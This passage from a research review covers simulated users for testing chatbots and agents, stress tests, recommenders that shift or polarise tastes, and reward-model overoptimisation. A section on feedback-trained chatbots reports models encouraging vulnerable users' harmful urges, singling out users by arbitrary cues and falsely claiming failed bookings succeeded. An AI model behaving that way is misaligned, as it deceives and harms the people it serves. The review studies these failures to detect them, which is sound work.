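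Simulated users rated how practical the chatbot's answers were at an average of 1.997 on a scale from 0 to 2. Outside annotators gave the same conversations an average of 1.82, and real people gave their own conversations 1.57. Some of the gap between 1.57 and 1.82 may reflect better answers or easier tasks, because the real people did different tasks and talked to GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models, while the simulated users talked only to GPT models. Even so, the simulated ratings would be of little use for comparing systems, because they are so close to the maximum that a better system has little room to score higher.

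### Whether simulated users flatter the agent

In Zhou and colleagues' study, the agent completed 63.6 per cent of tasks with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, which the researchers describe as an "easy mode", and reached 77.8 per cent with the most favourable one. *MIMESIS* reports rates of 82 to 84 per cent with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash as users. It compares these with a human figure of 63.6 per cent, the same as Zhou and colleagues measured. If the figure comes from their study, part of the gap may be due to a better agent, because *MIMESIS* used GPT-5.5 as the agent and Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5.2.

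Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, reach a more mixed conclusion. They first ran all the retail tasks with GPT-4o as the agent and four models as the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0 per cent with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer who tested two agents with different simulated users could therefore mistake the effect of the users for a difference between the agents.

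For the comparison with people, they ran each task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They then picked 18 tasks, three for each possible number of successes from zero to five. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each tried four of them. With US participants, the agent succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time on tasks where it had always failed with the simulated customer, and 39.0 per cent of the time on tasks where it had succeeded three times out of five. The simulation made the agent look worse than it was on the hardest tasks and better than it was on moderately difficult ones.

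Part of this pattern comes from how the researchers sorted the tasks. When the simulated success rate is zero, the human rate can only be the same or higher. Some tasks will also fail all five simulated runs through bad luck. If true success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent, tasks with no successes in five runs would succeed about 14 per cent of the time on average, and those with three successes about 57 per cent. The human results differ from these figures, so luck may not be the whole explanation, but each level contains only three tasks.

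Across all 18 tasks, the agent succeeded 50.0 per cent of the time with the simulated customer and 45.2 per cent with US participants. In both studies, overall success rates tended to be higher with simulated users, by about five percentage points here and by up to 14 in Zhou and colleagues' study. The studies used different agents, tasks and participants, so there is no reason to expect the same gap. A developer can't correct for the gap by subtracting a fixed number of points, because its size depends on the simulator, the tasks and the users.

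| Participants | Agent's success rate | Average gap from simulation, across difficulty levels |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The simulated success rate of 50.0 per cent almost exactly matches the rate for speakers of Standard American English (SAE), but it is nearly 11 points too high for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Among US participants aged 55 and over, the agent succeeded 52 per cent of the time with SAE speakers and 33 per cent with AAVE speakers. The difference between dialects remained after the researchers accounted for age, education and experience with AI. However, all the SAE speakers were White and all the AAVE speakers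 were Black, so the researchers could not separate the effect of dialect from that of other differences between the groups. The differences between countries were not statistically significant.

Conversations with simulated users and with real people also failed for different reasons. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 49 per cent of the simulated failures but only 24 per cent of the failures with real people. Users caused most of the latter, for instance by misunderstanding something or following only part of their instructions. A developer who studied only the simulated failures might concentrate on the agent's mistakes and do little to help it deal with confused customers.

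### Training simulators on human behaviour

Most of these simulators are general-purpose assistants that have only been prompted to act like a customer. An obvious alternative is to train them on real users' behavior.

*AlignUSER* trains a simulator on recorded shopping sessions. The model learns to predict which page will follow an action. It also compares what a real shopper did with three plausible alternatives, writes an explanation of why the shopper's choice made more sense, and learns to produce both the explanation and the choice. On new sessions, it predicted the shopper's exact next action 51.5 per cent of the time, compared with 21.5 per cent for GPT-4.1 and 24.2 per cent for SimUSER, an earlier simulator that relied on prompting. Without the comparisons, the trained model's accuracy was 37.3 per cent. The full model's purchase rate differed from people's by 2.5 percentage points,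 against 9.9 for SimUSER. A simulator can get nearly half of individual actions wrong and still come close to the overall purchase rate. But the test sessions came from the same kind of shopping site as the training data, and the researchers warn that the model may do poorly in situations people rarely reached.

Wei, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Mirroring Users*, trained small language models on feedback from eight domains, including films, books and news. In their method, UserMirrorer, a model sees a person's history and a list of items, and predicts which item the person chose. A stronger model first writes possible reasons for each choice. The researchers kept cases where the stronger model was much more certain than a weaker one, and dropped those where none of its reasoning led to the person's real choice. This filtering removes accidental clicks, but probably also people whose choices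 are hard to explain.

One model was tested on predicting which of five items a person had chosen, where guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. Training raised its accuracy from 22.7 to 55.0 per cent in seven of the domains. The researchers did not know what else the person had seen in these domains, so they filled the lists with other items, some chosen at random. On news data, which recorded the actual lists, accuracy rose only from 19.9 to 34.0 per cent. The constructed lists may have been easier because they contained items the person would never have considered, so the news result is a better guide to how the simulator would perform on a real service.

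Training on human data did not guarantee good results on τ-bench. The four specialised simulators that Zhou and colleagues tested had indices of 67.2, 62.0, 59.8 and 46.9, all well below the best general-purpose models. The agent succeeded less often with these simulators as customers than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' difficulty in following complicated instructions. UserLM-8B, for example, sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) reports that assistants also appear to perform worse with more realistic simulated users, so a low success rate could result from either a realistic simulator or a poor one.

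Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, found the same weakness in chatbot conversations. UserLM-8B conveyed 64 per cent of the information in its instructions, while GPT-5.6 Sol conveyed 80 per cent but sounded much less natural. They trained a new simulator, UserLM-2.0, with rewards for conveying the information and for fooling a detector that distinguishes simulated users from real ones. They counted a conversation as valid if it conveyed at least 80 per cent of the information, ended properly, avoided basic mistakes and fooled at least one of three detectors. By this measure, 46.2 per cent of UserLM-2.0's conversations were valid, compared with 14.1 per cent for the best earlier simulator and 80.2 per cent for real conversations. However, a detector trained specifically to recognise UserLM-2.0 gave its conversations an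 average 9 per cent probability of being real. The simulator has been trained and tested only on chatbot conversations, and with only one assistant.

The simulator trained in *MIMESIS* scored higher on the User-Sim Index than GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Its training data include people's own accounts of why they sent each message, and it is also trained on 13 difficult behaviours, such as changing its requirements partway through. This is good evidence that human data can make a simulator more realistic if the training also teaches it to stick to a task. When tested with nine other simulators, agents trained with the *MIMESIS* simulator also did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user, but the researchers did not test those agents with people.

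### What paid participants cannot show

Participants in the τ-bench studies were playing a role, with no order of their own at stake and a researcher's instructions about what to want. A real customer might give up, become angry about the money, or not know exactly what to ask for. Zhou and colleagues also used GPT-5 to remove conversations in which participants seemed to play their part badly. In a check on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected six of the 40 that a researcher considered acceptable. If this filtering mainly removed confused or careless participants, the remaining ones would be more cooperative than real customers, and the simulators would be even less realistic than the index indicates.

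A simulator that resembles people on average may also rank two agents incorrectly. Suppose half of all customers write very short messages, and these are exactly the customers with difficult requests. Agent A succeeds 40 per cent of the time with them and 90 per cent with everyone else, so its overall rate is 65 per cent. Agent B is the better choice because it succeeds 70 per cent of the time with both groups. Now suppose a simulator also produces short messages half of the time and difficult requests half of the time, but independently, so only a quarter of its conversations combine them. Agent A's rate rises to 77.5 per cent while Agent B's stays at 70, and the developer picks the wrong agent. The User-Sim Index would not reveal this error from the share of short messages, because that share is the same for the simulator and real customers.

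To check a simulator's ranking of agents, researchers need to test several agents with both people and simulators. The human tests by Zhou and colleagues and by Seshadri and colleagues each used only one agent. SimulatorArena, a 2025 benchmark described in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, comes closer by comparing human and simulator-based ratings of 18 assistants on mathematics and writing tasks. Zhou and colleagues note that its simulators agreed better with people when given user profiles, but say it is unclear whether such findings apply to agents that use tools.

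A direct test would require many human conversations when the agents perform similarly. If one agent succeeds 64 per cent of the time and another 69 per cent, researchers would need about 1,400 conversations with each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, assuming the conversations are independent. Zhou and colleagues collected 495 in total. They recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. A small set can show that a simulator badly misjudges an agent, but not that it reverses the order of two similar agents.

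## Stress tests with simulated users

A stress test examines how a system behaves under rare or difficult conditions. For a chatbot, that might mean a conversation with someone who loses patience, hides a drinking problem or believes whatever the chatbot writes. It might also mean months of use that gradually change what a person wants.

Real people are poor subjects for stress tests. If 2 per cent of users are easily misled, a random sample of 1,000 conversations will include only about 20 with such users, and an untested chatbot could harm them. A simulator can produce 1,000 conversations with simulated users of this kind without putting anyone at risk. It can also run through months of recommendations quickly.

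The developer must therefore choose which users the simulator plays. Tennenholtz and colleagues at Google call a simulator *controllable* if it allows this. It takes an extra input, the *control*, which can be a personality, a goal or a way for the conversation to end. They show that controllable simulators trained with a common method give wrong test results, even if they reproduce the logged users perfectly.

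### Labels taken from finished conversations

The method starts with logged conversations between people and an existing chatbot. A language model reads each full conversation and labels it, for example as "the user ended up frustrated". The simulator then learns to predict each user message from the label and the conversation so far. To test a new chatbot on frustrated users, the developer gives the simulator that label.

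But the old chatbot may have caused the frustration by misunderstanding people. The simulator learns that users with this label write angry messages, so it will send them even to a new chatbot that understands everything. Tennenholtz and colleagues call this *look-ahead bias*, because the label contains information about answers that the old chatbot had not yet given.

In one example, a user makes a vague request and a shopping assistant recommends one of two items. Users buy item 1 in 80 per cent of cases and item 0 in 20 per cent. The old assistant recommended each item half of the time, so half of its conversations ended in a purchase. The simulator therefore labels half of its users "bought" and the other half "left".

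A new assistant that always recommends item 1 would have a true success rate of 0.8, but it would score 0.5 in the simulator because the label determines in advance whether each simulated user will buy, whatever the assistant recommends. An assistant that always recommends item 0 would also score 0.5, although its true rate is 0.2, so the test cannot distinguish the best possible assistant from the worst.

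The general formula compares how often a conversation occurs in simulation with how often it would really occur. When each conversation has one definite label, the ratio is

simulated frequency / true frequency = Π_t P(label | before answer t) / P(label | after answer t)

Both probabilities in the ratio come from the old logs. For a purchase after item 1, the ratio is 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, which reduces the true probability of 0.8 to 0.5. For a user who leaves after item 1, it is 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5, which raises the true probability of 0.2 to 0.5. The bias disappears only if the assistant's answers are unrelated to the label.

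### Why the mismatch grows with each turn

If a developer instead fixes the label and studies only successful conversations, the mix of conversations still depends on the assistant, because the assistant affects which ones succeed. In another example from Tennenholtz and colleagues, users open with request A or request B equally often. The old assistant succeeds with every A and half of the Bs, so two thirds of its successful conversations open with A. A stricter new assistant succeeds with half of the As and a tenth of the Bs, which raises that share to five sixths. A simulator of successful conversations trained on the old logs still opens with A two thirds of the time.

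Weights could correct this, as in inverse propensity scoring. Each conversation that opens with A would count (5/6) / (2/3) = 1.25 times, and each one that opens with B would count (1/6) / (1/3) = 0.5 times. These weights have an average of 1 and a variance of 0.125. Later turns multiply the weight by further corrections. If the correction at every turn has a variance of at least η, the variance of the final weight after T turns is at least

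(1 + η)^T − 1

With η = 0.125, this is 0.80 after 5 turns, 2.2 after 10 and 9.5 after 20. The effective sample size is roughly the number of conversations divided by one plus the variance, so for 1,000 simulated conversations of 20 turns it would be about 95 at most. Tennenholtz and colleagues call this *controllability collapse*. Leaving out the weights avoids the extra variance, but the simulated users then behave as if they were still talking to the old assistant.

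The variance grows geometrically only if every turn adds some mismatch. A user message that reveals nothing about how the conversation will end needs no correction and adds no variance. The paper therefore overstates the problem when it treats any change of assistant as enough to cause geometric growth.

### Three remedies

The simplest remedy is to use only facts fixed before the conversation, such as the user's age, first request or experience with computers. The assistant cannot have influenced these, so they cause no look-ahead bias. But logs seldom record such traits. In the paper's own experiments, a language model inferred each user's "cognitive profile" from the whole conversation, so a user whom the assistant had confused could still be profiled as a confused person.

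Another remedy replaces the single label with a state that changes from turn to turn. A language model infers the user's mood, mental effort and current intention from only the conversation so far. The simulator learns to generate this state and then the user's next message. A good answer can improve the simulated user's mood, but the developer can no longer request a frustrated user. To restore some control, Tennenholtz and colleagues let the developer set the starting mood and a rule for how it changes. Under a "low-patience" rule, for example, repeated misunderstandings or long-winded answers quickly worsen the user's mood.

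Another option is to keep the label and tell the simulator which assistant it is talking to. During training, the simulator receives each assistant's *system prompt*, its developer's standing instructions. It can then learn how successful conversations differ between strict and lenient assistants. If the prompt is secret, a description of the assistant's observed behaviour can replace it. The simulator still has to extrapolate when an assistant is unlike any in the training data.

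### Results on two datasets

The researchers tested these ideas on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The label in this table summarizes how the whole conversation went.

| | People | Simulator with no control | Simulator with label | Simulator with changing state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns per conversation | 4.31 | 3.55 | 7.37 | 4.78 |
| Words per turn | 113 | 86 | 81 | 110 |
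| Conversations with highly detailed requests | 11.5% | 11.3% | 24.5% | 21.1% |
| Conversations with step-by-step refinement | 48.4% | 32.3% | 28.7% | 30.2% |
| Conversations with the task unresolved | 85.4% | 91.1% | 83.2% | 76.8% |

With the label, simulated users talked for much longer than people and were twice as likely to make highly detailed requests. The changing state largely corrected the length of conversations and messages, but the share of detailed requests was still almost twice the human figure, and the share of unresolved tasks was further from the human figure than with the label. These results do not support the claim by Tennenholtz and colleagues that the changing state "resolves these distortions". Look-ahead bias explains little of the shortfall in step-by-step refinement, since most of that shortfall also appeared in the simulator with no control.

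General-purpose models prompted with a user profile followed it too closely. A language model rated how well conversations matched their profiles on a scale from 0 to 1. Real users' conversations scored 0.72 against cognitive profiles drawn from the same conversations, while the prompted simulator scored 0.90 and its scores varied much less. A stress test with such a simulator could consist of many near-copies of one stereotypical confused user. A simulator trained on the logs followed profiles too loosely, scoring only 0.56.

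The second dataset, ConvApparel-V2, contains conversations between people and shopping assistants with different styles. The researchers trained simulators on nine footwear assistants and tested them on four others. With a very terse assistant, people wrote 11.7 words per turn and expressed negative feelings in 11.9 per cent of conversations. The standard simulator, which had a label but no information about the assistant, wrote 25.4 words per turn and was negative in 26.8 per cent of conversations. A simulator with both a changing state and the assistant's system prompt nearly matched people, at 11.8 words and 12.2 per cent.

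The researchers tested for the predicted growth in variance by measuring how much total word count varied between users. With the standard simulator, the variance was 1.76 times the human figure in two-turn conversations and 7.19 times in conversations of six turns or more, so the ratio grew by about 42 per cent per turn. With the changing state alone, the ratio rose only from 1.14 to 1.44, so most of the improvement did not require the system prompt. The measurements fit the theory but are too imprecise to confirm it. The 95 per cent interval around 7.19 runs from 1.18 to 16.27, and the intervals for two, three and four turns all include 1. Word counts are also only an indirect measure of the weights in the theorem.

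The experiment closest to a stress test measured how often each of the four unfamiliar assistants frustrated its users. The researchers ran 500 simulated conversations per assistant in each condition.

| Assistant | People | Label "ends frustrated" | Average patience | Low patience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain Expert (dry, long-winded) | 13.4% | 77.4% | 14.8% | 38.6% |
| Efficient Matchmaker (very terse) | 11.9% | 75.6% | 16.6% | 32.4% |
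| Enthusiastic Rambler (easily distracted) | 8.9% | 75.2% | 11.0% | 14.6% |
| Empathetic Listener (supportive) | 8.1% | 78.0% | 9.8% | 9.8% |

The label made frustration six to ten times as common as among people, and almost equally common with every assistant, so a developer could not tell from these rates which assistant handles frustration best. With the average-patience rule, the rates were within five percentage points of the human ones, which is good evidence that this kind of simulator can predict ordinary frustration.

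The low-patience column separates the assistants much more clearly, but there is no group of impatient people to compare it with. Part of the result also follows from the rule that users lose patience with long-winded answers, which made a long-winded assistant likely to do badly.

### Recommenders that change people's tastes

A recommender can frustrate a user within minutes but may take months to change their tastes. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) showed early on that a user model learned from logs can estimate such changes before anyone uses a new recommender.

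Their model takes the lists of items a user has seen and the user's choices, then estimates the user's current tastes. A fixed formula, similar to the click formula in Chen and colleagues' user model, converts those tastes into the probability of choosing each item on the next list. Training adjusts the estimates until the probabilities fit the logged choices. To test a new recommender, the developer has it propose a list, draws a choice from the model, adds the list and the choice to the user's history, and repeats.

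Carroll and colleagues used synthetic users whose tastes they knew, because a real person's tastes can't be observed directly. Each taste and each item is a direction on a circle, and an item's value to the user is the cosine of the angle between them, from 1 for a perfect match to −1 for the opposite direction. At each step, users tend to move towards tastes that they expect the recommender to satisfy, based on what it has just shown them. Their tastes start at around 130 degrees. Users with tastes near 80 degrees, and especially near 270, make more predictable choices and so are easier to please. The researchers deliberately designed the simulation this way to give the recommender an incentive to change users' tastes.

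One stress test used a mixture of recommenders to generate 10,000 logs of ten choices each. A new recommender then learned by trial and error, through reinforcement learning, to maximise engagement over all ten steps. It shifted users' tastes far from where they started and made them similar to one another. Measuring engagement does not reveal this problem, because by the end users liked what they were getting.

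The researchers therefore added two scores. The first measures how well the chosen items match the user's initial tastes. The second measures how well they match the tastes the user would have developed with a recommender that showed random content, a rough estimate of how tastes would change naturally. A recommender that leads users to like what they once disliked gains engagement but scores lower on both. The penalised recommender maximised the sum of engagement and these two scores.

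| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial tastes | Value by natural tastes | True total | Learned model's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement only | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| With penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 | 14.87 |

The penalty kept users much closer to their original tastes but reduced engagement by about 30 per cent. The learned model ranked the two recommenders correctly but underestimated the difference between them. It understated the harm from the engagement-only recommender, estimating its value, measured by users' initial tastes, at 1.28 instead of −0.08.

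Both of those recommenders had learned by interacting with the synthetic users themselves, which a company would want to avoid with real people. When Carroll and colleagues trained them on the learned model instead, the ranking was still correct. But the model estimated a total of 7.17 for the engagement-only recommender, the one a stress test most needs to catch, when the true figure was 3.36. Its estimate for the penalised recommender was much closer, at 15.15 against a true figure of 15.52.

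The model also lost some accuracy when predicting how logged users' tastes would have developed with the random recommender. Carroll and colleagues attribute this partly to the change of policy and partly to uncertainty about each user's initial tastes. The policy change was fairly mild, because in half of the logs the recommender already showed an unfiltered mix of content 80 per cent of the time. A real recommender might differ far more from its predecessors, and real tastes depend on much more than the last few lists.

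### A recommender that polarised its users

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023; first circulated in 2021) tested whether a recommender would learn to make people's politics more extreme. The simulated users followed rules written by hand, not learned from logs. The recommender showed each user 30 articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user, for example, initially clicked on 40 per cent of left-wing articles and 10 per cent of the others.

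One rule made users more polarised when they saw articles from the opposing side. A left-wing user who received a right-wing article became more likely to click on left-wing articles, with the probability capped at 75 per cent. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on studies of social media users, though they simplified it greatly.

The rule can make it worth showing people articles they dislike. Suppose a strong left user has 22 articles remaining, and seven right-wing articles are enough to raise the chance of a click on a left-wing article to its maximum of 75 per cent. Showing only left-wing articles would bring 22 × 0.4 = 8.8 clicks on average. Showing the seven right-wing articles first, then 15 left-wing ones, would bring 7 × 0.1 + 15 × 0.75 = 11.95.

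The recommender used Q-learning, a method that estimates by trial and error how much reward each choice will eventually bring. It learned to show left-wing and centrist articles in roughly the first quarter of the session, which revealed the user's politics. In the second quarter, it showed left-wing users mostly right-wing articles, and in the second half it returned to left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It did not learn to polarise centrists, and it used the same strategy on users it had not been trained on.

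Under Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, a recommender exploits *user tampering* if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if recommendations could not affect users' later preferences. A developer can make this comparison in a simulator by switching off that effect, which is impossible with real people, and retraining the recommender.

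They also report that a simple alternative earned nearly as many clicks. It recommended articles at random for the first ten steps, then recommended only from the source with the highest click rate. They take this to suggest that the unsafe strategy was unnecessary. But about a third of those ten random articles came from the opposing side, so the alternative accidentally polarised left-wing and right-wing users too. The comparison does not show how well a recommender would do if it avoided polarising anyone.

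### Chatbots trained on simulated approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what a chatbot learns when it is rewarded for users' approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. Another language model took the user's point of view and rated each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, and trained the chatbot to produce more like the first group and fewer like the second. They then repeated the process with new conversations.

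Some simulated users talked about an urge to drink, gamble or steal. Others asked whether to try something risky, asked political questions, or wanted to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event. The booking tool always failed, but users could not see the error. When every simulated user's approval could be exploited, the chatbot learned to exploit it within a few rounds of training. It encouraged the harmful urges and told users that failed bookings had gone through. When one simulated user, a pharmacist with a gambling problem, was thinking of selling medication from the pharmacy to buy lottery tickets, the chatbot called the plan clever.

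Most people with a gambling problem would probably not reward a chatbot for encouraging it, so the researchers divided users in the conversations about harmful urges into two groups. Vulnerable users, described in background notes as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, approved of encouragement, while the others preferred sound advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving the rest appropriate advice. This earned the most approval, because any single approach would have displeased one group.

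In further experiments, half of the users were vulnerable, but the notes no longer contained the obvious clue. In one, the two groups differed only in their favourite colour. The chatbot learned to target users who liked red, and it learned this faster than it had learned to target gullible users. In another, both groups opened with identical messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by their replies. Of its conversations with vulnerable users, 75 per cent were harmful, compared with 20 per cent of those with other users, who did not want encouragement. Williams and colleagues point out that these percentages would probably change if vulnerable users were rarer.

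Standard safety tests missed the problem. After training with 2 per cent vulnerable users, the chatbot scored about the same as before on benchmarks for toxic language and for *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, probably because the benchmark questions did not contain the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour. A random sample of 200 conversations like those in training would have included about four vulnerable users, so the failure was common enough to find.

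The researchers tried two remedies during training. Adding ordinary safety examples improved the benchmark scores but hardly reduced the harmful behaviour, even when these examples made up as much as three quarters of the data. Using GPT-4o mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking conversations the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and started talking users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such bad weather. GPT-4o mini often failed to recognise this as harmful.

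Williams and colleagues say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how often it would. Their instructions largely determined what the simulated users rewarded, and their booking tool always failed, which is unrealistic. They got similar results with Google's Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, so the effect is not specific to Llama, but all of these models are small by current standards.

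They also cite a study with real people, published at about the same time, in which Wen and colleagues found that training on human feedback can teach language models to mislead evaluators about whether answers to factual questions and programming tasks are correct. This supports the idea that chatbots can learn to exploit human judgment, but it does not show that they would single out vulnerable people, because a model usually has no information about the evaluators who will judge it.

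### What failures and clean results show

If a finished chatbot gives dangerous advice to a simulated user, that one conversation shows that the failure is possible. A person could send the same message, and a reviewer can read the answer. The conversation does not show how common the failure would be, because the developer deliberately chose difficult users.

The evidence is weaker when the apparent failure is in the simulated user's reaction. In the shopping experiment, the label caused most of the frustration, so a reviewer would have been wrong to blame the assistants. Experiments that train a system on simulated users have a similar limitation. They show what the system would learn if some people reacted as the simulated users do, but not whether people do react that way. For instance, there is real evidence that opposing views can polarise people, but Kasirzadeh and Evans chose the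 size of the effect in the tampering experiment themselves.

A clean result depends even more on the simulated users. Thousands of conversations without a failure show only that failures are rare with those users. For example, the chatbot that learned to target people who like red could pass a test of any size if no simulated user mentions a colour.

Many known faults of simulators also make a system more likely to pass a stress test. General-purpose models tend to play users who are more cooperative and easier to please than real people, and models that follow a profile too closely produce less varied users. A chatbot that handles a thousand polite, articulate simulated users in distress may still fail with someone who answers in three words and leaves out important details.

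A developer can check how sensitive a stress test is by running it on systems with known faults, such as the chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained, which the sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks largely failed to detect. If the stress test catches 15 of 20 faulty systems, the best estimate is that it misses a quarter of such faults, although with only 20 systems the true share could be anywhere from about a tenth to nearly a half. This check covers only the kinds of fault that someone thought to build. Replaying recent real conversations with the new version, as OpenAI has done before release, can bring in users whom nobody thought to simulate, but most samples will still miss the rarest of them.

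## Experiments on optimising against a preference model

A preference model can rank finished systems fairly well and still mislead a developer who uses its scores to pick answers or train a system. The highest-scoring answer usually wins partly because it is good and partly because the model overrates it.

Suppose a chatbot writes 16 answers to a question and a preference model scores them. The answers' quality varies with a standard deviation of 1, and each score is the quality plus an unrelated error that also has a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest score is about 2.5 above the mean, but the answer that gets it is only about 1.25 better than the mean. The other 1.25 is error, even though the preference model's errors average out to zero over all answers.

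Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. When quality and error are both normally distributed, the share of a high score that reflects real quality is the variance of quality divided by the total variance. Here both variances are 1, so the share is one half. Choosing from more answers still gives users better ones, but quality rises only half as much as the score. With 1,000 answers, the highest score is about 4.6 above the mean, and the quality of that answer is about 2.3 above the mean.

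If the preference model's error rises by more than its score among high-scoring answers, selecting for higher scores gives users worse answers. Gao and colleagues give the example of a model trained only on answers that improve with length. The model learns that longer is better and keeps rewarding length after the extra words stop helping. Another paper, *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. As selection against such a model gets stronger, the answers it favours go from slightly longer or more apologetic to mostly padding or apology.

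### Best-of-n sampling and KL divergence

In best-of-n sampling, which gives the user the highest-scoring of n answers, a larger n means stronger optimisation. Reinforcement learning instead changes the chatbot itself, so researchers need a measure that applies to both methods. They usually use the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how far the optimised policy π has moved from the original policy π₀:

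KL = Σ_a π(a|x) log[π(a|x) / π₀(a|x)]

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the optimised policy from the original is the average, over answers sampled from the optimised policy, of the logarithm of how many times more likely that policy is to give the answer than the original was. It is zero when the policies are identical. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*.

For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on n. As before, an answer that outscores a fraction F of the original policy's answers becomes n × F^(n−1) times as likely. The logarithm of this is log n + (n − 1) log F, and for the winning answer log F averages −1/n. Therefore

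KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16, this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats. The formula holds if no two answers tie. Otherwise, it gives an upper limit.

### The gold-model design

Researchers have to measure quality at many stages of optimisation to find the point at which it stops improving. Detecting a one-point difference in approval takes about 39,000 human labels per version, so following a chatbot through ten stages would take about 390,000.

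Gao and colleagues at OpenAI avoided this cost with a *gold model*, a model that stands in for true human preference. Theirs was a reward model with 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. On up to 90,000 of these comparisons, they trained smaller preference models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each preference model, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

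The preference model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

In the best-of-n formula, α is the initial rate of improvement and β determines how soon the gain turns into a loss. Both constants depend on the preference model. The table uses the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2.

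| Answers per question (n) | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.99 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 1.22 |
| about 1,400 | 6.25 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 |
| about 200 billion | 25 | 0 |

The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2.5, a divergence of 6.25, and returns to zero at d = α/β = 5, a divergence of 25. Choosing from sixteen answers gives 79 per cent of the maximum gain. With these constants, a developer who picks from a few hundred answers would not see quality fall.

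Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further, but its divergences are not comparable with those of best-of-n. In the experiments, it needed far more divergence both to reach the peak and to pass it. The two methods looked much more alike in plots of the gold score against the preference model's score rather than against divergence.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then found that it still fitted at n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot be right for very small changes, because its slope becomes infinite at zero.

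Larger preference models were harder to exploit. β fell smoothly with size, roughly linearly in the logarithm of the number of parameters, and the gold score reached a higher peak. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons even the large models did little better than guessing. The size of the chatbot mattered less. A chatbot with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

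### Training without a separate preference model

Some newer methods skip the preference model and train the chatbot directly on people's choices between answers. The best known, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), makes the chatbot more likely to write the preferred answer and less likely to write the other one, relative to the original chatbot. This gives each answer an implied score, β log[π(a|x)/π₀(a|x)], where β now controls how strongly training holds the chatbot to its original behaviour.

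Overoptimisation also occurred without a separate preference model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained language models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two similar methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of β. GPT-4 judged how often the summaries beat those in the dataset. As the models diverged further from their starting point, this win rate rose and then fell for all three methods. When β allowed large changes, the models often did best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, showed little or no decline under IPO.

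This happens partly because the comparisons give no information about answers outside the dataset. Suppose there are three possible answers, A, B and C, and the dataset records only that one person preferred A to B and another preferred B to A. If the original model was equally likely to write A and B, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the trained model keeps them equally likely. The loss is therefore the same whether the model writes A and B half of the time each, or writes each 0.1 per cent of the time and C, which nobody has judged, the remaining 99.8 per cent.

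The usual accuracy check did not detect the problem either. Among models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found no relation between how accurately the implied scores predicted preferences and how good the summaries were.

### How much optimisation a dataset can support

Training on more comparisons makes a preference model more accurate, so a developer should be able to optimise harder against it. Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how much harder. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives one from a simplified model of the problem.

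In their model, each possible answer has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A fraction p of all answers is relevant to any one question. The developer has M comparisons and lets the policy move at most K nats, on average, from an original policy that chooses without any knowledge of the rewards. The average gain in true reward is then at most

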